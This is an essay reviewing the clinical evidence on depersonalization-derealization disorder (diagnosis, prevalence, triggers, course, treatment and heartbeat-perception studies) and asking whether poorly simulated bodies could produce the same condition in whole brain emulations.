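# Depersonalization-derealization disorder as a possible result of poor simulated embodiment in brain emulations

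## Depersonalization, the sense of the body, and what an emulated brain would need

Depersonalization-derealization disorder (DPDR) is a psychiatric condition in which people feel cut off from themselves, their bodies or the world around them, while knowing that they and the world are real. Many also say they have stopped feeling emotions. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* (Sedeño, Couto and colleagues, 2014) quotes a patient who described feeling "as though my body is an empty, lifeless shell" and seeming to walk in "a world I recognize but don't feel".

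Some researchers suspect that depersonalization-derealization disorder (DPDR) is related to how the brain handles signals from the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. If they are right, the disorder could matter for whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal processes. An emulated brain would have no organs, only whatever artificial body its builders supplied, and early versions of such a body would probably be crude. It is unclear whether the emulated person would develop something like DPDR, or whether anyone would notice. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the evidence has to come from patients, from people who have lost bodily sensation, and from experiments and models.

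### What the diagnosis requires

Depersonalization is a feeling of detachment from one's own body, thoughts, feelings or actions. Derealization is a feeling of detachment from one's surroundings, which seem unreal, dreamlike or distant. Spiegel's *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder* summarises the diagnostic criteria in DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's current manual. The patient must have persistent or recurrent episodes of one or both, know that the unreality is only a feeling, and have symptoms that cause significant distress or impair social or working life. The clinician must also rule out better explanations, such as seizures, ongoing drug use, panic disorder or major depression.

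ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, describes the disorder in nearly the same way. In the ICD-11 text on Find-A-Code's *6B66 Depersonalization-derealization disorder*, depersonalization includes the sense of being an outside observer of one's own thoughts or actions, and the exclusions include head injury and diseases of the nervous system. Read strictly, such exclusions might rule out the diagnosis for an emulation with a faulty body, since its symptoms would have a known physical cause. But whether it would have the experiences matters much more than whether it would qualify for the diagnosis.

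The 2013 wording in Macmillan's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* includes emotional and physical numbing among the examples of depersonalization, and the ICD-11 entry for the symptom, on Find-A-Code's *MB27.0 Depersonalisation*, does much the same. Numbing is therefore one form depersonalization can take, and a person can have DPDR without it. People can also be numb for other reasons, most obviously depression.

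In both manuals, the diagnosis requires intact "reality testing", meaning that the patient can still tell how things are from how they feel. A man who feels like a robot may have DPDR, but if he believes that he is a robot, he has something else, probably a psychotic disorder. Spiegel describes severe cases in which patients obsess about whether they exist, or repeatedly check whether their perceptions are real, but still know that the strangeness lies in their own experience.

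An emulation complicates this criterion. If it knew what it was, it would correctly believe that the table in front of it was a computation. Derealization would instead make the table look flat, far away or lifeless. An emulated person could in principle know that a table was simulated and still find it perfectly solid, so it would be a mistake to count the statement "none of this is real" as a symptom.

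### Four components and a questionnaire

Sedeño and colleagues set out the four components that clinicians usually describe. The first is disembodiment, a sense of disconnection from the body. Their patient, a 23-year-old man they call JM, sometimes felt his hands grow or shrink and his body float, and his voice sounded distant and unfamiliar to him. The second is emotional numbing, an inability to experience emotion or empathy. Patients still express emotion more or less normally, so the loss is much more obvious to them than to observers. The third is a change in memory called anomalous subjective recall, in which patients remember events from their lives, or imagine things, without the sense that the memory or image belongs to them. The fourth is derealization, which patients often compare to a fog, a veil or a pane of glass between them and the world.

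Researchers measure depersonalization with the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a 29-item questionnaire that normally covers the past six months. *Tracking Potentiating States of Dissociation* includes the item "Familiar voices (including my own) sound remote and unreal" and one about weeping or laughing without seeming to feel any emotion. For each item, respondents rate how often the experience occurs, from 0 (never) to 4 (always), and how long it lasts, from 1 (a few seconds) to 6 (more than a week). An experience that never occurs scores 0 for duration, so each item adds between 0 and 10 points and the total ranges from 0 to 290.

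The usual cut-off is 70. According to *Top-Down Influence Leads to a Reduced Sense of Body Ownership*, this threshold picks up 75.5% of patients, which means that about one in four scores below it. Scoring above it is no diagnosis either. In *Zoomed out*, a survey of people living through a COVID-19 lockdown, the average score was 49.3 with a standard deviation of 35.9. That puts the cut-off little more than half a standard deviation above the average respondent, and it is hard to believe that everyone past it had the disorder. (Lockdown may well have pushed the scores up.)

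The scale has four subscales, one for each component, and it is not clear how closely they are related. Correlations between them ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 in the lockdown sample, but Sierra and colleagues had earlier reported correlations of only 0.23 to 0.34. The lower figures better fit the view in *Fractionating the unitary notion of dissociation* that clinically significant depersonalization-derealization is best understood as a syndrome, a cluster of changes in different parts of experience. If that view is right, the components could have partly separate causes, and a poorly simulated body might cause numbness without making the world seem unreal, or the reverse.

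### Passing episodes and the lasting disorder

Brief episodes are common. Dilkes, Gillmeister and Daughters (2026), in *Childhood and contemporaneous inflammation in depersonalisation and derealisation*, estimate that up to 74% of people have depersonalization or derealization at some point in their lives, and that about 1 to 2% would qualify for the disorder.

The 74% figure is the highest in a review of older surveys, whose lifetime rates ranged from 26 to 74%. Such a wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Dilkes and colleagues had a similar problem with their data from a British birth cohort. At age 12, 8% of participants said that they had at least sometimes felt that they were not a real person, but at age 24 only 3% did. The question was whether they had *ever* felt this, so the percentage could not have fallen if the same people had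 answered accurately both times. Perhaps the participants forgot, or took "ever" to mean "lately", or perhaps the affected ones dropped out of the study.

The figure for the disorder is firmer. *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (Yang, Millman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that had used a diagnostic interview or a questionnaire with a clinical cut-off. Nine covered the general population, and five of those gave rates between 0.76% and 1.9%. The lowest of the five came from the largest sample, 13,182 German adults aged 35 to 74. The outliers were none of 40 adults in Puerto Rico, 9.7% of a community sample in Israel, 11% of a group of American undergraduates and 11.9% of German pupils aged 12 to 18. The surveys of German pupils and German adults both used a two-item short form of the Cambridge scale, so the questionnaire alone cannot explain the gap between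 their rates. Age probably explains some of it, since Yang and colleagues conclude that the disorder is more common among adolescents and young adults. Rates are also far higher among psychiatric inpatients, at 17.5 to 41.9% across samples from three countries.

For an emulation, the gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. A large share of ordinary brains can enter this state, and most of them leave it again, so a spell of unreality in a newly started emulation would be unremarkable. A state that lasted because its cause lasted would be more worrying. Severe stress, a common trigger in patients, often passes, but a faulty simulated body would keep sending the same faulty signals until somebody repaired it.

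### How the brain senses the body

Interoception is the sense of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. Proprioception is the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving, which depends on receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints. Exteroception is the perception of the outside world through sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Someone who climbs a staircase in the dark feels the handrail by exteroception, the bend of the knees by proprioception and the pounding heart by interoception.

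The builders of simulated bodies are unlikely to serve the three equally well. For sights, sounds and moving limbs, they can draw on decades of work in computer graphics, audio and robotics. Far less work has gone into simulating the signals a brain receives from internal organs such as the stomach.

In rough outline, conscious feelings of the body's condition begin with receptors in the heart, blood vessels, lungs and gut, which respond to stretch, pressure and chemical changes. The vagus nerve carries many of their signals to the brainstem, while other fibres carry signals up through the spinal cord. The brainstem uses some of these signals at once to adjust heartbeat and breathing without conscious involvement. Some signals continue through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the insula, a region of cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain. According to Sedeño and colleagues,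 the posterior and middle insula map the state of the organs, and the anterior insula integrates this map with the brain's other processing. At that point the condition of the body can become a conscious feeling. The somatosensory cortex, better known for its part in touch, provides a complementary pathway.

The same anatomy gives a reason to connect the internal organs with feelings of unreality. Sedeño and colleagues cite brain imaging in healthy people that links the right posterior insula, which receives signals from these organs, to the sense that one's body is one's own. They also cite studies of brain damage that link the same region to the sense of owning a limb. This overlap is suggestive, but it does not establish that signals from the organs produce the sense of ownership, because one region can have two separate functions. Sedeño and colleagues treat poor interoception in DPDR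 as a hypothesis to test.

### What an emulation is, and why it would need a body

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to match its target's outputs, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. They call a model "whole brain" when it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

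This distinction is why evidence from patients is relevant to the question. The diary model might complain of feeling unreal because the diarist had, and we could learn nothing about bodily signals from its complaints. An emulation of a human brain would contain a working model of the insula and the pathways that normally carry signals to it. If depriving those pathways of input disturbs a biological brain, it should also disturb a faithful copy.

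Much of that depends on what "faithful" means. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and a model can meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still be inaccurate. An emulation might be numb because its builders had modelled some chemical messenger badly, and then no improvement to its simulated body would help. Talk of an emulation "suffering" from DPDR also assumes that it would feel something, a question Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside. Someone who rejects that assumption can still ask whether the emulation's internal processes and reports would come to resemble a patient's.

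A brain in a computer would need a body because much of what a brain does depends on feedback from the organs. For example, when blood pressure rises, the walls of the large arteries stretch, and receptors in them fire faster. The brainstem responds by slowing the heart and letting the blood vessels relax. The pressure then drops, the receptors fire more slowly, and the brainstem reduces its response. An emulation of the brain alone would include only the brainstem's part of this loop. The brainstem would send the signal to slow the heart, but there would be no heart to slow and no receptors to register a change. The same is true of breathing, digestion, sweating, shivering and every limb movement.

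An emulated brain needs simulated embodiment, meaning an artificial body and surroundings that send it signals and respond to its commands. Zanichelli and colleagues write that software must decode brain activity into behaviour such as speech or movement, and encode light and sound from the environment for the brain to receive. It must also encode signalling molecules such as hormones, which act locally or throughout the body. Simulated nerves alone, however good, would leave out the chemical side of hunger and fear.

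Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation must include the entire body and nervous system or whether the brain alone is enough. They treat this as an open question to be answered by experiment. Researchers also have little experience to draw on, because they do not yet routinely connect brain models to a body and an interactive environment, even for the small animals whose brains they can model today.

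### Three claims

The idea that poor embodiment would give an emulation something like DPDR is really three claims:

1. A crude simulated body weakens or distorts the interoceptive input that reaches the emulated brain.
2. Weak or distorted interoceptive input causes chronic feelings of unreality and emotional numbing.
3. The resulting state could pass unnoticed.

Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. Even if every crude body garbles its signals, the emulated brain might adapt within weeks, as people adapt to many other changes in their senses, and no chronic state would develop. Even if bad input reliably causes feelings of unreality, engineers might avoid the problem by building a body that is crude in most respects but simulates the heart and gut carefully, or by feeding plausible signals straight into the brainstem. And even if chronic unreality were common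 among emulations, it might be obvious because the emulated people complained about it from the first day.

The claim about going unnoticed is also ambiguous, because either the emulated person or outside observers might fail to notice. Patients with DPDR generally know that something is wrong, and knowing that the unreality is only a feeling is part of the diagnosis. This suggests that an emulated person would notice too. Outside observers might not, since human patients can wait years for a diagnosis, and observers might have less experience with emulated people than doctors have with humans.

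The hypothesis requires all three claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. It is easy to mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three. For example, a study that finds blunted heartbeat perception in patients is relevant to the link between interoception and feelings of unreality, but not to whether simulated bodies will be crude.

### Four faults, and a different problem that may look the same

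"Crude" covers several different faults, which may well have different effects.

- Signals can be missing. The builders give the emulation eyes, ears and limbs but no digestive system, and the pathways that once carried signals from the gut carry nothing.
- Signals can be thin. Real lungs report their stretch continuously, through a great many receptors, and the simulated lungs report only "in" or "out".
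- Signals can be mismatched. The emulated person sees a hand resting on the table while the signals from the joints place it in the lap.
- Signals can be unresponsive. The builders record a real person's heartbeat in full detail and play it back in a loop. A fright makes the emulated brain order a faster pulse, and the pulse does not change.

The looped heartbeat shows why it helps to distinguish these. It is complete and detailed, and in a quiet room it would not conflict with any other signal the brain received. An engineer who checked only the quality of the incoming signal would miss the fault, which appears when the brain tries to change the body's state.

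All four are faults in the brain's input. In central suppression, bodily signals do arrive, but the brain discounts them. Most people with DPDR have working hearts, lungs and guts, and presumably working nerves to carry the signals. If their sense of the body has faded, the more likely explanation is that the brain gives those signals too little weight at some stage of processing. An emulation with no simulated gut would have nearly the opposite problem, because its brain could process gut signals but would never receive any.

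The biggest obstacle to reasoning from patients to emulations is that a patient's brain may be actively discounting bodily signals, while an emulated brain may not be receiving them. The two conditions might feel alike, because in both of them little bodily information reaches the anterior insula. They might also feel quite different, because the brain is in a different state in each. The second could also lead to the first, since an emulated brain that received mismatched or unresponsive signals for long enough might learn to discount them, and might go on doing so after the builders had repaired the simulated body.

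Builders could also make the reverse mistake and spend a long time looking for a fault in the simulated body when the cause is in the copied brain. If the person whose brain they copied already had DPDR through central suppression, a faithful emulation would inherit the suppression and report that the world seemed unreal, even with an excellent simulated body.

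## What patient surveys show about onset and course

Most of what psychiatrists know about how DPDR starts and how long it lasts comes from three case series, each from a single clinic or research unit. *Depersonalisation disorder* (Baker, Hunter et al., 2003) covers 204 people who had contacted a research clinic in London. The researchers gave 124 of them a full psychiatric examination and reached the other 80 by telephone or questionnaire. *Feeling Unreal* (Simeon, Knutelska et al., 2003) reports interviews with 117 adults in New York. *A case series of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* (Michal, Adler et al., 2016) compares patients in Mainz, Germany, with 1,129 people who had depression without DPDR. The London rates of anxiety and depression in the table below come from *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* (Dunalska,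 Lewandowska et al., 2026), a review of 300 studies.

| | London | New York | Mainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Baker and colleagues | Simeon and colleagues | Michal and colleagues |
| Patients (men, women) | 204 (112, 92) | 117 (62, 55) | 223 (125, 98) |
| How they arrived | Referrals to a research clinic | 73% through advertisements, 18% on their own initiative, 9% through a physician | Almost all on their own initiative, after searching the internet |
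| Mean age at onset | 22.8 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Anxiety disorder | About 40% | 64% at some time in life | 43% |
| Depressive disorder | 62%, by the patients' own report | 73% at some time in life | 85% |

The New York patients fell ill about seven years earlier, on average, than the others. Fewer than 20% of them fell ill after age 20 and only about 5% after 25, compared with 22.8% of the Mainz patients after 25. Michal and colleagues suspect that the internet brought them older patients who would previously have gone uncounted. The New York average also includes people who had felt unreal for as long as they could remember, which lowers it.

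Onset in middle age was rare in all the surveys. Simeon and colleagues speculate that adolescence is a vulnerable time because a solid sense of self is still forming. But the low rate of late onset may not carry over to an emulation of a 60-year-old, because the emulation would wake up with an entirely new body, and people of that age almost never go through such a change.

About half of the New York patients said the disorder came on within hours or days. The other half said it developed over weeks or months, or could not remember a time before it. For 56%, the symptoms had been continuous from the start. Another 38 patients had separate episodes, and 13 had episodes that merged into a continuous state over months or years, as we would expect if repeated episodes can become a habit. The London patients also tended to have a chronic, persistent disorder. We cannot use the Mainz series to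 estimate how often symptoms are continuous, because the clinicians there only diagnosed people whose symptoms had already lasted at least a month without a break.

*Depersonalisation disorder* reported that earlier onset was associated with more severe symptoms. Simeon and colleagues found no such relationship (correlation −0.01), and severity in their sample was also unrelated to how long the illness had lasted or whether it had begun suddenly.

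### What patients say set it off

Simeon and colleagues asked all 117 patients what had immediately preceded the disorder, and 57 (49%) could not name anything. The others most often named severe stress (29 patients, 25% of the total), followed by cannabis (15, 13%), panic attacks (14, 12%), depression (10, 9%), hallucinogens (7, 6%) and a viral illness (5, 4%). Two patients named ecstasy and one named ketamine. Some gave more than one answer.

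Patients reported these triggers from memory, on average 16 years after the events. People who fall ill usually look for a cause, and a terrifying night on cannabis is much easier to remember than a slow change in how the body feels. The three series also included no one who had gone through the same stress or smoked the same drug and stayed well, so we cannot use them to estimate how risky any of the triggers is.

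**Severe stress.** There is good evidence that stress can bring on a passing episode. Dunalska and colleagues cite a study of 203 students in which 47.3% reported at least one moderate symptom of depersonalization after an oral exam. The evidence that stress causes the lasting disorder is weaker. The Mainz patients reported fewer current stressors than the depressed patients did (7.7 against 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 20), and those with more stress did not have worse depersonalization. Stress may matter less in DPDR than in depression, or these patients may be poor at noticing what stress does to them, as Michal and colleagues suspect from their clinical experience. The missing correlation with severity is weak evidence either way, because nearly everybody at the clinic had severe symptoms, and a correlation is hard to find when most scores are near the top of the scale.

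Fino, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous and cumulative trauma, trauma appraisals, and depersonalisation-derealisation*, tested whether people who have experienced more trauma feel more unreal. They used data from 562 adults in two regions of Colombia with a long history of armed conflict, who were due to answer questionnaires three times over 18 months. Conflict-related violence, sexual victimisation, witnessed suffering and childhood abuse or neglect did not predict who would feel unreal, or how strongly. Together, these experiences explained about 2 to 5% of the variation. Accidents, illness and environmental hazards seemed to raise the odds by 31%, but the link was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

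The one strong predictor in the Colombian study was a person's score for other dissociative experiences, but both scores came from the same eight-item questionnaire, which makes the result less informative. Only 177 participants had complete data for all three waves. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, although the results looked much the same without them. Everyone in the study had lived through at least one major stressor, so it cannot show whether people with some trauma are worse off than people with none.

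**Panic and anxiety.** Feelings of unreality are normal during panic. In one study that Dunalska and colleagues cite, 49 of 61 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to escape) had them during attacks. An attack might therefore start chronic DPDR in a few people, but most people with panic disorder evidently do not develop it.

Panic disorder is also unlikely to be the usual cause. In New York, 36 patients had had it at some time, but it had typically begun after the depersonalization, though a single panic attack could still have come first. A general tendency to be anxious is a better candidate. The Mainz patients were about twice as likely as the depressed patients to have a parent with an anxiety disorder (14.7% against 7.9%). Michal and colleagues also cite a study that followed children into adulthood, in which teachers' ratings of anxiety were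 the only predictor of severe depersonalization at age 36. But Dilkes and colleagues found that anxiety at age 7 did not independently predict depersonalization or derealization in their British birth cohort, though they measured each symptom with only one question.

**Depression.** Most patients in all three series had been depressed, but only 9% of those in New York named depression as the trigger, and major depression had usually started later than DPDR. Being cut off from one's feelings for years could well make a person depressed, so DPDR probably causes some of the overlap. Černis, Antonović and colleagues (2025), in *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target*, looked for research that could separate cause from effect. From 3,740 search results, they kept 24 studies on depression, 28 on anxiety and 42 on psychosis, excluding those that showed only a correlation.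 They judged the evidence on depression too sparse for a conclusion. They thought that anxiety and DPDR might share some habits of thought. In the few psychosis treatment studies where depersonalization improved, psychotic symptoms improved too, but most of these studies were reports on single patients.

Simeon and colleagues had earlier found that, among 49 patients, those who reported more childhood emotional abuse had higher depersonalization scores. In Mainz, 44.7% of patients reported emotional abuse above the questionnaire's clinical threshold, but the depressed patients had almost identical scores after adjustment for age and sex. Emotional abuse may make people more prone to psychiatric illness in general, while something else determines whether they develop DPDR. Such abuse is not necessary for DPDR, since 42.2% of the Mainz patients reported no significant childhood trauma.

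**Cannabis and other drugs.** The case for drugs as a trigger is more convincing than for most other triggers, because the onset is often abrupt and patients can date it. Still, very few of the many people who use cannabis develop DPDR. Simeon and colleagues suggest that those who do have some prior vulnerability, perhaps genetic, or that a bad trip changes their sense of self so frighteningly that it acts as a trauma. Some, but not all, of the New York patients described such a trip. The study excluded people with a current substance use disorder, so it may have undercounted cases that began with drugs.

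No patient in New York named fatigue as the original trigger, but 15 said that tiredness or lack of sleep made their symptoms worse, and 4 said that good sleep helped. Five blamed a virus, which raises the possibility that inflammation plays a part. This would matter for emulation because a simulated body might leave out the signaling molecules that immune cells release.

Dilkes and colleagues tested the idea with blood samples from the British cohort. Levels of interleukin-6, one such signalling molecule, at age 9 were not associated with feelings of unreality at 12, 17 or 24. Contrary to their prediction, each standard deviation of extra C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation, at age 9 was associated with 80% lower odds of derealization and 65% lower odds of depersonalization at age 24. Such a strong association with one childhood blood sample is hard to believe. Only 77 people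 in that analysis reported derealization at 24, and only 48 reported depersonalization, so the result needs replication.

*A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people who attributed their feelings of unreality to meditation with 61 who attributed them to something else, usually stress or anxiety. Average scores on the Cambridge scale were 92.8 in the meditation group and 108.5 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The meditation group found the experience considerably more pleasant, but 77% of those in the group who rated it also called it unpleasant at least some of the time. They had meditated for a median of 175 hours before their first episode, and 22 of them had done 100 hours or less.

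Of the 44 meditators who answered the question, 25 described at least one item on the scale as a permanent shift. However, only four of the 121 participants had a psychiatrist's diagnosis of DPDR, and half of the meditators had also had such experiences from other triggers. Everyone in the survey had already felt unreal, so it can't be used to estimate how often meditation has this effect.

### How long it lasts, and whether it goes away

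The New York patients had been ill for 15.8 years on average, about half their lives, and the Mainz patients for 7.6 years. These figures almost certainly exaggerate how long a typical case lasts, because people who are ill for decades have more time and more reason to respond to an advertisement or find a clinic than people who recover within months. Michal and colleagues concede that they may have seen only chronic patients who were unhappy with their treatment. To learn how many people recover, researchers would have to find new cases in the general population and follow them, which none of the three series did. The British cohort comes closest. Derealization at age 12 was more likely than depersonalization to be present again at 17 and 24, but participants answered only one question per symptom at each of the three ages, so the data cannot show what happened in between.

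DPDR can outlast whatever set it off, which is more worrying for emulation. In the New York study, a large proportion of the patients whose disorder had begun with depression or panic later recovered from those conditions but not from the feelings of unreality. Simeon and colleagues propose that the chronic state can become independent of its original trigger. If so, repairing a faulty simulated body might come too late to end the disorder. This is uncertain because patients whose depersonalization cleared up along with their panic would never have joined the study.

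While it lasts, the disorder can be severe. Clinicians in Mainz rated 35.2% of their patients below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning, a level at which German patients usually qualify for inpatient psychotherapy. Many of the New York participants held full-time jobs, but often said poor concentration kept them from work that matched their training.

Treatment has a poor record. The New York patients had tried many drugs, but only two kinds seemed to have helped. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, had definitely helped in 10 of 35 courses, and the most common type of modern antidepressant in 9 of 60. Psychotherapy had definitely reduced the symptoms in only 2 of 92 cases, though most patients found it helped them understand or cope with their condition. Two randomized trials, one of the antidepressant fluoxetine and one of the anticonvulsant lamotrigine, found no benefit over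 placebo. Again, patients whose treatment had worked were less likely to volunteer for the research.

Little had changed twenty years later. *The Treatment of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (2023), a systematic review, covers 41 studies with 300 participants. Only four of the studies were randomized trials, and 26 were case reports.

In the newest trial, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder (CBT-f-DDD)* (2025), Hunter, Ring and colleagues randomly assigned 30 patients in London to usual care or to cognitive behaviour therapy adapted for DPDR. This therapy tries to change the beliefs and habits that keep the problem going, such as constantly checking whether one still feels unreal. Scores on the Cambridge scale fell by an average of 16.9 points with the therapy and 5.5 points without it. The therapy group started at a median of 112, so a patient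 who improved by the average amount would probably still have scored well above the cut-off of 70.

The trial was only meant to find out whether a larger one would be practical, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. It easily could be, because the therapy group started with only 13 people, individual changes in that group had a standard deviation of 43.6 points, and only 63% of all participants completed the final assessment.

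Hunter and colleagues also describe two earlier audits of patients at a specialist clinic. In one, 29% of 21 patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder after therapy. In the other, 36 patients improved by about 36 points more during therapy than while on the waiting list. Hunter and colleagues think biases may have inflated those results. Still, some patients seem to get better after years of illness, which suggests the state is at least sometimes reversible.

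### A quiet body is not among the usual triggers

If weak signals from the organs were a common cause of DPDR, one might expect some patients to report feeling less from their bodies before the world became unreal. None of the triggers in the New York list fits that description. Severe stress and panic have nearly the opposite effect, since the heart pounds, breathing speeds up and the brain receives more signals from the body than usual. Drugs such as cannabis and ketamine act directly on the brain. Sedatives did better than most other drugs, which may also be relevant.

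This pattern fits central suppression more easily than missing input. A brain overwhelmed by bodily alarm might turn bodily signals down and then fail to turn them up again. Presumably, hardly any of these patients had lost the signals themselves, so the case series provide little direct support for the idea that missing signals cause the disorder. They do not refute it either, because half of the patients had no explanation, and a gradual loss of bodily signals is the sort of cause they might have overlooked.

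An emulated person might also get DPDR from stress, as some biological people do. Waking up as software in a body that feels wrong would presumably be very stressful, and the surroundings would be strange. Eleven of the New York patients said that travel or unfamiliar places made their symptoms worse. If fear were enough to start the disorder, a perfect simulation of the heart and gut might not prevent it.

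The meditation practices that had triggered episodes in the survey by Pons and colleagues included focusing on the breath and doing body scans, in which meditators move their attention slowly through the body. Meditation looks like an exception because a person sitting still usually has a calm body, but these meditators were paying more attention to bodily signals than most people ever do.

The things that relieve symptoms offer some support for the other side. Ten New York patients said exercise helped, and six named physical stimulation, which could be contact or even pain. Simeon and colleagues write that some patients seem to be in a "low-arousal, shutdown state" that lifts with more stimulation. Perhaps extra signals from the body make a person feel real again. But exercise also takes people's minds off themselves, and 14 patients said concentrating on a task helped. Sixteen got relief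 from relaxation, meditation or yoga, and 46 had found nothing that worked.

In the Mainz series, patients with DPDR were about as depressed and anxious as the comparison group but complained less about physical symptoms, scoring 11.2 against 13.5 on a 30-point scale. Michal and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the patients' detachment from their bodies. The difference could also reflect who visits the clinic. The comparison patients came from a department of psychosomatic medicine, which treats many people with unexplained physical symptoms, and 21.5% of them had a disorder of that kind, compared with 2.7% of the DPDR patients. To find out whether people with DPDR feel their bodies less, researchers have to compare what patients report with what their bodies are doing at that moment.

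## Whether patients sense their bodies less: heartbeat tasks and brain responses to the heartbeat

Interoceptive accuracy is how well people's reports of bodily events match the measured events. The heartbeat is the easiest bodily signal to use for this comparison, because electrodes on the skin record exactly when each beat happens. Most of what researchers know about interoceptive accuracy in DPDR therefore comes from studies of the heartbeat.

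### Counting beats and judging tones

In the heartbeat counting task, participants sit still and silently count their heartbeats between two signals, without taking their pulse. They repeat this for several intervals of different lengths. The score for one interval is

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

and the final score is the average over all the intervals. Suppose a woman's heart beats 30, 54 and 90 times in three intervals, and she counts 24, 27 and 72. She is off by 6, 27 and 18 beats, so she scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, and her average is 0.7. A perfect count scores 1.

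Critics doubt the task because people can score well without feeling their heartbeat. Anyone who knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute can work out a plausible count from a guess at how long the interval lasted. Even counting seconds gives a fairly good score, 0.79 for a man whose heart beats 76 times a minute. The formula also compares only totals, so a missed beat and an imagined one cancel out.

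The heartbeat discrimination task is harder to fake. Participants hear tones triggered by their own heartbeats and judge whether the tones coincide with the beats or lag behind them. Researchers score it with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A hit means calling coinciding tones "synchronous", and a false alarm means calling delayed tones "synchronous". The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who answers "synchronous" to 6 of 10 coinciding series and 4 of 10 delayed ones scores 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. Guessing gives 0 on average. However, participants must attend to the heart and the tones together, so a low score could reflect trouble combining the two.

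### Normal scores in people who feel cut off from their bodies

Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014), in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*, gave both tasks to 24 patients from the Mainz clinic and 26 healthy volunteers. The patients had felt depersonalized for 8.3 years on average. Sixteen also had major depression, and 11 took antidepressants. The researchers expected the patients to do worse.

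| Average score | Patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Depersonalization Scale (0 to 290) | 142.9 | 5.7 |
| Its items on anomalous bodily experiences (0 to 90) | 41.8 | 0.6 |
| Heartbeat counting (1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Heartbeat discrimination (d′, 0 is guessing) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated clarity of body parts (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The two groups differed greatly on the depersonalization scale, but none of the last three differences was statistically significant. The ratings in the bottom row came from a questionnaire about how precisely people could feel body parts such as their toes, tongue and shoulders at that moment. So patients with severe feelings of disembodiment said they could feel their body parts about as precisely as the other group did. Michal and colleagues suggest that patients perceive their bodies normally but have difficulty integrating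 those perceptions into a sense of self.

The questionnaire also covered the cerebellum and the left heart valve, which nobody can feel. Patients gave these slightly higher ratings than the volunteers did (1.3 against 1.1). Michal and colleagues think patients may rely more on beliefs about their bodies than on what they perceive, but a difference of 0.2 on two questions is weak evidence for this.

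The similar counting scores may not mean that patients feel their heartbeats as well as volunteers do. In both groups, scores fell as heart rate rose (correlations of −0.42 in patients and −0.48 in volunteers), and guessing would produce this pattern. Someone who counts seconds instead of heartbeats scores 1 if their heart beats 60 times a minute but only 0.75 if it beats 80 times. Michal and colleagues offer another explanation, that a faster heart pumps less blood with each beat, which makes the beats harder to feel. Both explanations could be true. But if guesswork contributes much to the scores, patients and volunteers would score similarly even if the patients felt almost nothing.

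The discrimination task avoids that problem, but both groups did little better than chance on it, so it could hardly have revealed a deficit. Scores on the two tasks were also barely correlated (0.21 in the whole sample), which is strange if they measure the same ability.

The study was also small. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, it cannot rule out that patients are worse at counting by about 0.12, or around two-thirds of the standard deviation within each group. Michal and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a small difference, but doubt that one could explain such overwhelming feelings of disembodiment. That seems right for a small deficit but is less clear for a moderate one. Patients with more severe depersonalization tended to count slightly worse and discriminate slightly better, but neither correlation was significant.

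The patients' anxiety might have hidden a deficit in heartbeat perception. Michal and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which accurate perception was more common in people with panic disorder than in healthy people, and their own patients were much more anxious than the volunteers. However, the more anxious patients were no more accurate than the less anxious ones.

Salami, Andreu-Perez and Gillmeister (2021), in *Symptoms of depersonalisation/derealisation disorder as measured by brain electrical activity*, interpret the Mainz data as a sign that patients have trouble sustaining attention to the body. The hypothesis is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it so far. Patients' discrimination scores went from 0.72 in a short training round to 0.35 in the main test, while the volunteers' scores went from 0.34 to 0.61. The difference between these changes was just significant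 (p = 0.043), but neither group's change was significant on its own. The training round had only ten trials, and the researchers ran this analysis because they had already noticed the pattern.

### One patient who did worse

Sedeño and colleagues found the opposite in JM, the 23-year-old man whose hands seemed to grow and shrink. They asked him and five healthy men to tap a key in time with their heartbeats. JM tapped along to recorded heartbeats as well as the others, and also to his own heartbeat when he could hear it through headphones, so he could tap and follow a rhythm. Without the sound, however, he did significantly worse in three of four attempts.

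Tapping is supposed to let researchers check each response against a particular beat. But if a participant's heart rate was below about 70 beats a minute, Sedeño and colleagues counted any tap from 125 milliseconds before a beat to 750 milliseconds after it as correct. (The paper gives these figures as fractions of a millisecond, presumably a slip for seconds.) At 65 beats a minute, beats are about 923 milliseconds apart, so this window covers 95% of the time. A participant could score well by tapping at roughly the right speed, so guessing is a problem here too. JM may have felt his heart less, or he may have guessed its speed badly.

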